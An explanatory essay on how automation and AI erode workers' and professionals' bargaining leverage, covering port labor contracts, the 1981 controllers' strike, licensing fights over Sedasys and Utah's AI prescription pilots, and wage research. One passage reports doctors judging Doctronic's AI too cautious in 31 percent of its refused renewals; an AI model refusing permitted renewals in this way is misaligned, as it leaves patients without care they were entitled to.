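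Keesling estimates that the employers had saved nearly $4.1 billion in labor costs by the late 1970s, compared with moving the same cargo at the 1960 rate. The two funds of the 1960s cost them about $63.5 million. This comparison overstates what the employers gained from the deal, because containers and a changing mix of cargo would have saved labor under any contract that allowed them, and Keesling warns that the figures can't separate these causes. The workforce shrank, but the men who stayed did well, and the employers' labor cost per hour rose from $4.13 to $15.53, nearly doubling after inflation.

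Containers also took work off the docks. A shipper could now pack one at a factory or an inland warehouse, where the workers often belonged to the Teamsters, the truckers' union, or to no union. The ILWU struck over this in July 1971 and shut its ports for 134 days in all, with a break when President Nixon obtained an injunction. According to the federal labor statisticians' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, the settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week, and employers agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. Within months a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, along with older rules that reserved some of the packing for the union. The union couldn't bring back work that had moved inland, even though it could close every port on the coast.

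The American Journal of Transportation cites figures from Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, to argue that accepting machines saved jobs. Between 1960 and 1970 the number of registered dockworkers fell by about 10 percent on the West Coast, to 14,381, and by 35 percent on the East and Gulf coasts, where resistance was stronger. Growing trade with Asia also helped the western ports in those years, so the bargain explains only part of the difference. The decline in the West continued, and the Pacific Maritime Association's *1996 Annual Report* (1997) lists 8,410 registered longshoremen, clerks and foremen.

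The ILWU made a second bargain in 2008, when it accepted robotic terminals. The contract stated that robots and other technologies would replace some equipment operators. The Pacific Maritime Association reminded the port of this in its *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), when a union local tried to stop an automation project by appealing its coastal permit. By 2023, three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had some automation, according to a study California commissioned from the UCLA Labor Center (2023).

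Employers and unions disagree about how automation affected jobs. An employer-funded study found that union hours at two automated terminals rose 31.5 percent between 2015 and 2021, against 13.9 percent at the others. But the automated terminals also handle far more cargo per acre, and some of that cargo may have come from neighboring terminals, which would then have lost hours. According to S&P Global, the East Coast union has shown its members a video that blames automation at the two ports for the loss of some 600 jobs.

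### What the 2024 strike won

On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days, once employers had offered a 62 percent raise over six years and the two sides had postponed talks on automation until January, as Fortune (2025) reported. Politics helped the union. President Biden declined to seek an injunction like the one Nixon had used, and in December President-elect Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced in February that nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved the contract.

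The *Master Contract* that the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) signed for the employers is narrower than the ban on automation many people describe. It runs to 30 September 2030.

| Equipment | Status until the contract ends | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction" | Banned | – |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships | Banned at every port | – |
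| Yard cranes on rails or rubber tires, installed after signing | Allowed, including by remote control | At least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving trucks and a ship at once; for ship work alone, a number that local negotiators set and both national parties approve |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Allowed as they are | Unchanged |
| Other technology that affects jobs | Allowed after agreement or arbitration | Case by case |
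| Minor technology that leaves jobs, staffing and hours alone | Allowed if the two heads of a joint committee agree | Unchanged |

The contract's technology article requires an employer to work out what new jobs a machine will create, and it sets a minimum of one operator for each new yard crane. Press reports said ports would have to hire new workers whenever they brought in new technology, but the article contains no such general duty.

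The definition of full automation also matters. A crane that works by itself while one employee watches is arguably not "devoid of human interaction." Dennis Daggett, a senior union officer, had complained before the settlement that rail-mounted yard cranes already did 95 percent of their work automatically, according to Recycling Today (2025). For new cranes, the contract therefore requires a union operator to control a container's vertical and horizontal movement to or from a ship or truck. That clause doesn't mention moves within the stack, though an appendix argues that people can do those too.

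Under the previous contract, employers could not introduce semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels," as quoted in Fortune (2024). The new contract also allows an arbitrator to decide. An employer notifies the union before buying equipment, and local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle it, and after another 30 days at most the dispute goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. For most machines, the union can therefore insist on about six months of talks plus arbitration, but then has to accept the result. Only the two bans give the union a veto, and they expire in 2030.

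An operator who breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers. A busy terminal could afford that. The union may also withhold labor from an operator who refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is probably the more serious threat.

Australian dockworkers are in a similar position but can't legally strike until their contract expires in 2028. Their union, the Maritime Union of Australia, is fighting a plan by the ports company DP World to introduce automated trucks at its four Australian container terminals. The union says the plan could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 percent of the dockers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*. It wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk. Because it can't strike, in 2026 it ran advertisements telling other Australians that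 their jobs would be next and asking them to press the government for controls on AI.

The dockers may lose more than two years of bargaining because of the delay. If DP World has most of the trucks running by 2028, a strike then will hurt the company much less than a strike now. News International's preparations at Wapping weakened the printers in the same way before they walked out. The union therefore has good reason to want the law changed first.

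### The watchmen of Los Angeles and Long Beach

The watchmen who threatened to strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in November 2026 belong to Local 26 of the ILWU. The unarmed watchmen check identification at terminal gates, patrol the yards and report safety problems. They make up about 2 percent of the union's workforce at the two ports. Schuler reported that, according to the employers, the six terminals the watchmen guard handle roughly 85 percent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 percent of Los Angeles's, or more than half of the combined total.

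Watchmen need much less training than crane operators. If only the 250 watchmen had stayed away, the terminals could probably have put supervisors at the gates. The danger for the employers was that the watchmen expected support from longshoremen, clerks and foremen, even though those workers had their own contract until 2028.

The employers say their last public offer would have raised a full-time watchman's average earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000, with a $3,200 bonus, free health care and better pensions. Even if all 250 watchmen worked full time, the raise would have cost at most about $7 million a year. An economist whose analysis the employers cited said the six terminals handled 6.2 million containers in 2025, so the raise comes to a little over a dollar per container. The same analysis linked the terminals to $885 billion of economic activity a year. That total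 covers everything connected with the cargo and doesn't estimate the cost of a strike, but a stoppage before Christmas would clearly have cost far more than the raise.

The old contract had expired in July 2025, and the two sides had extended it several times. On 20 November 2026, more than 110 trade groups, including the National Retail Federation and the US Chamber of Commerce, urged them to keep talking. They reached a tentative deal the next day, just as the last extension ran out. As of 22 November, members had yet to ratify it, according to The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026). The old contract would remain in force until they voted, according to Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

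Automation doesn't seem to have been an issue in the dispute. The employers' published offer covers pay, health care and pensions, and news reports don't mention machines. But the union said little in public and neither side released the terms, so the terms could include a clause on gate technology.

The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had just reported record traffic for September, and the cargo included equipment for AI data centers, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). A long port strike could therefore slow AI development as well as deployment, though less directly than a strike by the electricians who build the data centers. A port strike would also hold up toys, car parts and medical supplies, so the government would be under pressure to end it within weeks.

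### When the employer is the state

American air traffic controllers had at least as strong a position as any dockworker. On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 of them walked out, asking for higher pay, a shorter week and earlier retirement. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, had reached a tentative deal in June worth about $40 million, but its members rejected it. President Reagan said the new demands would cost $681 million. He gave the strikers 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who did not.

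The Federal Aviation Administration had prepared for the strike. It told airlines to cut their flights at the busiest airports, at first by half. Supervisors, controllers who had refused to strike and several hundred military controllers handled the rest, and within days the airlines were flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedule. The agency needed years to rebuild its workforce and restricted flights in the meantime. The union lost its legal right to represent controllers that October.

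The government replaced the strikers with people rather than machines. It found enough who already knew the job, then reduced the work to what they could handle. A port can do something similar by prioritizing perishable goods and medicines, but not for long. Canceled flights don't block the runway the next morning, while the containers a port leaves behind pile up.

The government was also willing to accept greater losses than a company would have. The airlines were not the employer, so their losses did not lead to the better offer that the simple model of employer concessions would predict. The government also had its other unions to consider. Federal law made the strike a crime, and giving in would have shown millions of public employees that an illegal strike could work. Most passengers put up with the delays, and many thought the controllers were already well paid.

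The striking controllers also got little support from other workers. Airline pilots and mechanics kept working, and Canadian controllers refused to handle American flights, but only for a couple of days. If the pilots had declared the reduced system unsafe and refused to fly, the supervisors filling in for the strikers would have had no planes to guide.

Air traffic controllers still held a choke point in 2019. On 25 January, five weeks into a government shutdown that had left them without pay, a small number of controllers at two control centers called in sick, which delayed flights into New York and Philadelphia. President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon. The absences were probably not the only reason, since other pressures had been building, but they did more visible damage than weeks of protest.

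### Whether a machine removes the choke point or moves it

Automation removes a choke point when it lets work bypass it. Once shipping containers were strong enough to travel, cargo could be packed in any warehouse instead of at the dock. An automated terminal gate is still a choke point because trucks have no other way in, but the people who can stop it may not belong to the old union.

In 2024 the ILA accused APM Terminals and Maersk of using gates at Mobile, Alabama, to process trucks without union labor, and the dispute held up contract talks. The employers replied that the gates had been running since 2008, according to FreightWaves' *What to know about ILA demands in potential port strike*. Such a gate still needs people to handle trucks the cameras can't identify. If those people are a software supplier's employees in another state, the union can no longer close the gate by refusing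 to work.

Remote operation raises the same problem for crane drivers. An operator who works at a screen instead of in a cab could in principle be anywhere, so a company with control rooms in two cities could shift work to one during a strike in the other. It could also have one person run several cranes, and so need fewer substitutes. The ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes and the rule of one operator per new yard crane guard against both for as long as the contract lasts.

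Unions have fought hardest to keep maintenance work. The East Coast contract reserves for union members the repair of cranes and other equipment they have always maintained, even if its power source changes. The ILWU's latest West Coast agreement fixes the number of mechanics at automated terminals, S&P Global reported. The union and employers still argue over which jobs at those terminals may go to outside contractors, according to SupplyChainBrain's *The Issues Already Shaping 2028's West Coast Port Labor Talks*.

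A mechanics' strike puts pressure on a terminal more slowly than a crane drivers' strike. If the cranes can run for two weeks before faults start to stop them, the strike costs the terminal very little during that time, and the terminal can fly in the manufacturer's technicians. The mechanics therefore need a strike fund that lasts longer, or a fault at a bad moment for the terminal. The technicians may also be trained already. On the East Coast, the contract guarantees the union as little as one mechanic on the job while a machine is under warranty, so the manufacturer's staff can do most of the repairs and learn the equipment first.

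Automation usually leaves fewer workers at the new choke point than at the old one. A smaller group is cheaper to satisfy, as the watchmen's dollar a container shows, and each member can win a great deal. It is also easier to replace. A guard company could find 250 people to check identity cards, but not thousands of longshoremen. The watchmen's leverage came mostly from the longshoremen, so a picket line at the gate would do much less harm to a terminal that had automated its cranes and trucks.

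## Doctors, lawyers and the protection of a license

A port watchman who refuses to work has leverage over a terminal only while nobody else can guard the gate. A doctor keeps leverage even when a substitute exists, because licensing law limits who may do the work. An unlicensed substitute is illegal even if it is cheaper or better, and its competence matters only as an argument for changing the law.

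Unlike strikers, doctors also keep earning while the licensing rule excludes others, and other people enforce the rule for them. Pharmacists refuse prescriptions from anyone the law doesn't authorize, state boards and courts pursue unlicensed practitioners, and insurers may decline to cover them.

Doctors hold their licenses individually, so even if most of them dislike a machine, one willing doctor can still sign off on its work. American antitrust law also makes it hard for a profession to refuse a machine together, because it treats doctors and lawyers in private practice as competitors. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken that law by jointly refusing court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. To keep a machine out altogether, a profession needs help from lawmakers or regulators.

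Members of a profession often hold most of the seats on the board that licenses it. North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth in places such as malls and salons. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided that a board run by practicing members of the trade can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it, which has given boards reason to be more careful.

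### Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine

Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera. It tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and prompted the patient by sound or vibration to squeeze a handset. It limited any increase in the dose if the patient responded slowly, and cut off the drug if the patient's oxygen fell too low or breathing stopped. A nurse or doctor without specialist training in anesthesia could run it.

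Sedasys could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 a procedure to between $150 and $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts*. Other press estimates put the anesthesiologist's charge as low as $600, still at least three times the machine's cost per procedure.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, agreed in 2008 to review Sedasys quickly. Its panel of outside advisers voted 8 to 2 in favor in May 2009, but the agency rejected the machine in early 2010. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved it that May. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the FDA approved it in May 2013. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the approval covered only minimal to moderate sedation, for those two procedures, in adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket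 Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) said the company would offer the machine only to facilities where an anesthesia professional was immediately available.

A limited launch began in 2014. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine in March 2016, when only a handful of American facilities had it.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had campaigned against Sedasys and dropped its opposition only once the machine was limited to routine procedures. Engadget lists the campaign as one reason for the slow sales. Propofol's label already gave anesthesiologists some protection by reserving this kind of sedation for people trained in general anesthesia, and in 2010 the FDA refused gastroenterologists' request to remove the warning.

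Weak demand and a change in company strategy may also explain the withdrawal of Sedasys. Demand may have been weak regardless of what anesthesiologists did. According to the FDA's summary, the usual practice at the time was for a nurse to give an older combination of drugs under the gastroenterologist's direction, which needed no anesthesiologist. A clinic that worked this way would have saved little by buying Sedasys. Where an anesthesiologist did attend, most of the saving would have gone to insurers and patients, while the clinic paid for the machine. On strategy, Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, quotes a spokesperson who said the firm wanted to concentrate on faster-growing products. The withdrawal came soon after Johnson & Johnson announced about 3,000 job cuts in medical devices.

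The restructuring explains why the company dropped a slow-selling product, but not why it sold slowly. Weak demand is a better explanation, and Johnson & Johnson's decision to leave the business suggests that Sedasys wasn't selling well in Europe or Canada either. Still, the anesthesiologists probably helped to weaken demand in the United States, because a clinic that must keep a specialist within reach has to pay for that specialist and loses part of the saving that made the machine attractive. They had no formal veto, since the decision belonged to the FDA.

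### Utah's waiver

Johnson & Johnson could give up on Sedasys because it had many other products. A start-up that sells only an AI doctor has more reason to persist, and in Utah it can ask the state to suspend the licensing law. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it run a "regulatory sandbox," a program that relaxes particular rules for an individual company in any industry, for a limited time and under supervision.

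Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through a chatbot, signed its agreement with the state in October 2025. Its AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The program covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment.

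The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state not to enforce its law against unlicensed practice for these renewals. Patients kept their right to sue. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic also bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI (Fortune, 2026), so insurers did not block its use.

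Utah argued that patients fall ill when their medication lapses. The Utah Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that renewals make up roughly 80 percent of all medication activity. Doctronic added in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors.

Nobody had consulted Utah's medical licensing board. Its chair, family physician Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the program from news reports of its launch in January 2026. He summed up the state's message as "And no, you don't have a say in it," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 20 April, eight doctors and three physician assistants on the 14-member board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah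 Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that the board serves "in an advisory capacity," that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded members that, under the open meetings law, a public body should reach such positions in public.

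The board had an official role and a stronger claim to expertise than the anesthesiologists' society, but it had no vote. It gained some influence afterward. The AI office set up a joint working group with the board, and officials removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat. The next company consulted the board before it began prescribing.

That company was Nolla Health, whose app can issue first prescriptions for acne, a larger step than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen. The app treats adults whose acne isn't severe, and it prescribes only creams and other topical treatments. It selects from approved treatment plans using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The program runs until 5 October 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026,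 *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

Both programs reduce the doctor's part in stages:

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | The AI issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterward | The AI issues prescriptions for 500 patients and a doctor reviews them daily |
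| 3 | Doctors check random samples | Doctors check a sample each week |

Doctronic had expected to leave the first stage after 250 patients, but it was still in it seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot's original term was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state extended it. On 9 October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still counted it among four pilots, along with Nolla, August AI for routine refills and Legion Health for mental health drugs. August AI had not yet started, and two of the state's main hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

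*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported on 4 November that no other state had yet let AI prescribe for acne. Patients skip the visit, but a doctor still sees each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.

A state can waive only its own law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot and has signaled that it will mostly leave the field alone. A later administration could reverse that position and stop these programs, regardless of what Utah had agreed to.

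Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed a separate license for AI medical services, often using a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system prescribe drugs if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared it. Illinois, by contrast, barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025 and set fines of up to $10,000.

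### Advice that people get for themselves

A company may not need a waiver if it deals directly with the public and describes its product as information. By the time Doctronic applied to Utah, its free chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations about people's health without a license from any state. But the chatbot couldn't supply prescription drugs, because patients have to get those from a pharmacist.

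Lawyers have less protection of this kind. All the states restrict the practice of law to lawyers, and many treat violations as crimes. Definitions of legal practice vary, but they usually include applying the law to a particular person's problem. People may still represent themselves in court and use any help they like in writing their own papers. Companies generally can't represent themselves, since federal courts require them to appear through a lawyer. An AI system that drafts good legal papers therefore threatens lawyers who handle evictions and small debts sooner than those who represent corporations.

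Lawyers have fought software before. In 1999 a committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court persuaded a federal judge to ban sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and leases, as unauthorized practice of law. Within months the legislature changed the definition of practicing law to exclude software that carried a conspicuous notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and the appeals court lifted the ban.

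In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of practicing law without a license, interfering with a settlement and abusing the court process. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim with the insurer asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the case, filing dozens of motions with ChatGPT's help. Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

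Nippon brought this suit because it had to pay to answer filings from the woman who took the advice. Neither she nor lawyers sued. If the claim succeeds, any company whose opponent uses AI to represent herself in court will have a reason to enforce the rule that only licensed lawyers may practice law. Nippon first has to persuade the court that a program practices law when a person uses it on her own case, and that OpenAI, rather than the woman, caused the expense.

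New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make a chatbot's operator liable for damage if the chatbot gave a "substantive response" that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The bill covers law, medicine, psychology, engineering and other licensed professions. People harmed could sue, and the operator couldn't avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The Texas exemption does nearly the opposite, making software legal if it carries a notice.

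A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026, but it still needed to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature. A law like this would also have to survive free speech challenges in court and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

S7263 would affect AI developers more directly than anything the Utah board could have done, because general chatbots routinely answer legal and medical questions. A developer could block such answers in New York, or keep providing them and pay damages. Either response would affect only deployment, so the developer could go on training its next model.

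The main argument against the bill is that many people have no professional to turn to. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Their alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. The counterargument is that people without lawyers are also the least able to notice when the advice is wrong, and the woman in the Nippon case may have been in that position.

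Attempts to loosen the rules have had mixed results. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted to train nonlawyer volunteers to advise people sued over debts. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the First Amendment probably protected that advice, but an appeals court threw out the ruling in 2025. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020, several years before the state had one for AI. Arizona has let nonlawyers own law firms since 2021.

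### One professional, thousands of decisions

Arizona's change allows an investor or a software company to own a law firm in which AI does most of the work and a few lawyers take responsibility for it. A licensed person's signature satisfies the law. A company can use the same arrangement in medicine without a state waiver, as long as a doctor reviews the cases.

The number of cases one professional can cover depends on how much they check. A doctor who needs three minutes to check a renewal can approve 140 in a seven-hour day. If the rules require a check on only one renewal in ten, the same doctor can cover 1,400 a day, or 350,000 in a working year. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today.

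In 2025, Britain's regulator of solicitors authorized Garfield, a law firm built around AI. Garfield recovers small debts and charges a few pounds for a letter. Its lawyer co-founder said he was checking every document at first and expected to check only a sample later, which is also the plan for the prescription programs in Utah. The regulator does not allow the system to propose case law, because AI models sometimes invent it.

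A professional's signature is more than a formality because the signer can be punished. Two New York lawyers had to pay $5,000 in 2023 after they filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and since then many lawyers have had a strong reason to read what they sign. In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah removed some of this pressure by promising not to discipline a doctor who is merely the "named prescriber" on the AI's prescription renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. The waiver lets a machine do licensed work and also makes it safer for doctors to lend their names to work they haven't examined.

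The profession as a whole finds this route harder to resist than a waiver, because the company needs only a few volunteers. Doctronic already had more than 100 Utah physicians in its network when it applied. The law still requires the company to find a licensed doctor. But the company can replace a doctor who charges too much for a signature or rejects too many of the AI's decisions with another doctor in the state, and by the end of the third stage it needs very few of them.

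### Whether licenses protect patients or incomes

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute says that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from economic fears. Economists have long been suspicious of occupational licensing in general. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that about 29 percent of American workers needed a license, and that having one was associated with roughly 18 percent higher pay. Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of people who get licenses. States that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's supervision provide a cleaner test. Kleiner and three colleagues found in 2016 that the price of a routine child checkup fell by 3 to 16 percent in those states, while infant deaths did not change.

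But licensing has sometimes saved lives. When American states began to require licenses for midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths in childbirth fell by around 7 percent, according to a 2020 study by Mark Anderson and colleagues. Many midwives then had little training, and patients had no good way to tell who was competent. Patients who use an AI system for the first time have much the same difficulty judging whether it is competent.

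Smith objects that Doctronic's list in Utah includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He also says he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The American Medical Association's chief executive told Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards. In that letter, it did not ask the state to reserve renewals for doctors permanently.

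Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects each time may be more careful than the practice it replaces. The company's claim to match clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time is limited evidence about renewals, because the figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measures agreement on treatment plans.

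In the first five months in Utah, the AI recommended prescription renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it refused to renew. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

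The income at stake is another clue to motives. Doctors complain about the time they spend on refills, many of which bring in no fee, so protecting income is a poor explanation for the Utah board's letter, unless members were thinking about what would come after refills. The anesthesiologists who opposed Sedasys stood to lose a large fee on each procedure, which makes their safety arguments easier to doubt, though it doesn't make them wrong. Dermatologists are closer to the anesthesiologists' position, since they charge for the acne visits that Nolla's app would replace.

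Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program began. Comparing patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed with similar patients who went through a clinic would test the safety argument far better than agreement rates do. Utah has put off measuring most patient outcomes until the later stages, when doctors will no longer approve each prescription.

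## Whether a veto survives when AI can do the holder's work

Utah's licensing board lost its argument over refills, but the state still had to waive a law before a machine could issue one. Most workers have no such law behind them. Their leverage depends on how badly an employer would miss them and for how long, and the argument that AI will end it has three steps:

1. Refusing to work wins concessions only while replacing the people who refuse is slow or costly.
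2. AI makes replacing them fast and cheap.
3. AI does so in many occupations at once, so people who lose their leverage in one trade can't regain it in another.

Marty Manley, a former union organizer writing for the conservative think tank American Compass, quotes the head of an AI company who fears that ordinary people will "lose their economic leverage, which breaks democracy." Manley is wary of such forecasts because earlier ones failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years.

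The argument doesn't depend on mass unemployment. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* supposes that people who lose factory and office jobs find new ones in care, teaching, hospitality and entertainment. It concludes that they would still be powerless, because a worldwide strike by podcasters or personal chefs would stop nothing important.

### Losing leverage before the machine arrives

Leverage depends, almost by definition, on being slow or expensive to replace. But it can weaken before a replacement exists. If both sides expect a machine to be able to do the work within a year or two, workers may ask for less now.

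Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model how the threat of automation affects wages. In their model, firms are most inclined to automate when business is good, which is also when workers would normally push for more, so wages rise less in a boom than they otherwise would. In 2019 BNN Bloomberg reported an earlier estimate by the two economists. Workers' share of American income had fallen from 63 percent in 2000 to about 56 percent, and their model suggested that it would have been around 59.5 percent without automation. Automation would therefore explain about half of the fall, though the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about when firms automate.

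Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found in American survey data that the threat of automation lowered pay even where firms had not adopted the technology, and lowered it more where unions were stronger. The study measured the threat with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. A likely reason for the union result is that union members have more to lose, because part of their pay comes from bargaining.

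In Germany, the threat of automation did more harm where unions were weaker. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimated that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but only in parts of East Germany with weak unions. The two results may be compatible. German unions mostly bargain for a whole industry in a region, so one factory's threat to buy robots puts less pressure on a union than it would in the United States, where unions usually bargain with one company at a time.

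Unions that protect pay may also lose jobs faster. Huetsch found that in American local labor markets since 1980, employment fell faster where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions, and that young workers lost the most. Firms that find layoffs expensive stop hiring before they automate. The OECD's *Automation and occupational wage trends* similarly concludes that collective bargaining holds up wages in routine jobs but increasingly reduces the number of those jobs.

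The best evidence on AI itself comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They followed pay in American knowledge industries before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared occupations whose tasks a language model could do with occupations whose tasks it mostly couldn't. Relative to occupations at the 10th percentile of exposure, those at the 90th saw median pay fall by 4.9 percent by 2025 and starting pay for new positions fall by 10.8 percent by 2026. They detected no change in employment. A threat effect would produce this pattern, but pay would also fall if firms wanted less of the work, and wage data can't easily separate the two.

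In the model in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a company that sells automation can profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because people find their work less meaningful once they have seen a machine do it. Employers may then have to pay people more to do the work, which makes the machine a better buy.

The threat of automation occasionally helps the workers who face it. Byambasuren cites research on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the early 1900s. Young people avoided the trade because they expected motor trucks to end it, so employers had to pay more to those who joined. Some workers today also feel they are in a stronger position because of AI. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that 14 percent of those who gained the most productivity from AI were more likely to ask for a raise. But that group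 was only 6 percent of the sample, so those more likely to ask made up less than 1 percent of it.

### Ten tasks and the last crew

AI rarely takes over a whole production process at once. Suppose a product passes through ten tasks in sequence, each done by a ten-person crew, and output stops if any crew stops. A stoppage costs the firm $100,000 a day. Training a new crew takes 90 days, and every crew can hold out longer than that, so the firm would pay a single crew up to $9 million to avoid a strike. But its profit is only $12 million a year, and if it gives in to one crew, the other nine will ask for the same.

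The table shows machines taking over one task after another. The last column divides the year's profit among the remaining crews, up to $9 million each. The numbers are invented and leave out any savings from the machines.

| Tasks automated | People left | Cost if every crew won $9 million | Most each person could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $90 million | $120,000 |
| 5 | 50 | $45 million | $240,000 |
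| 8 | 20 | $18 million | $600,000 |
| 9 | 10 | $9 million | $900,000 |

The last crew can do no more damage than it could at the start, but the firm can now afford to settle with it. A settlement would probably cost much less than the maximum. Doubling the pay of ten people who earn $80,000 each costs $800,000 a year, which is what the firm loses in eight days without output.

Then an engineer builds a machine for the tenth task. If the firm can start the machine in two days and it saves $500,000 over the period that a settlement would cover, the firm gains $300,000 by replacing the crew. The most each person could win falls from $900,000 to nothing.

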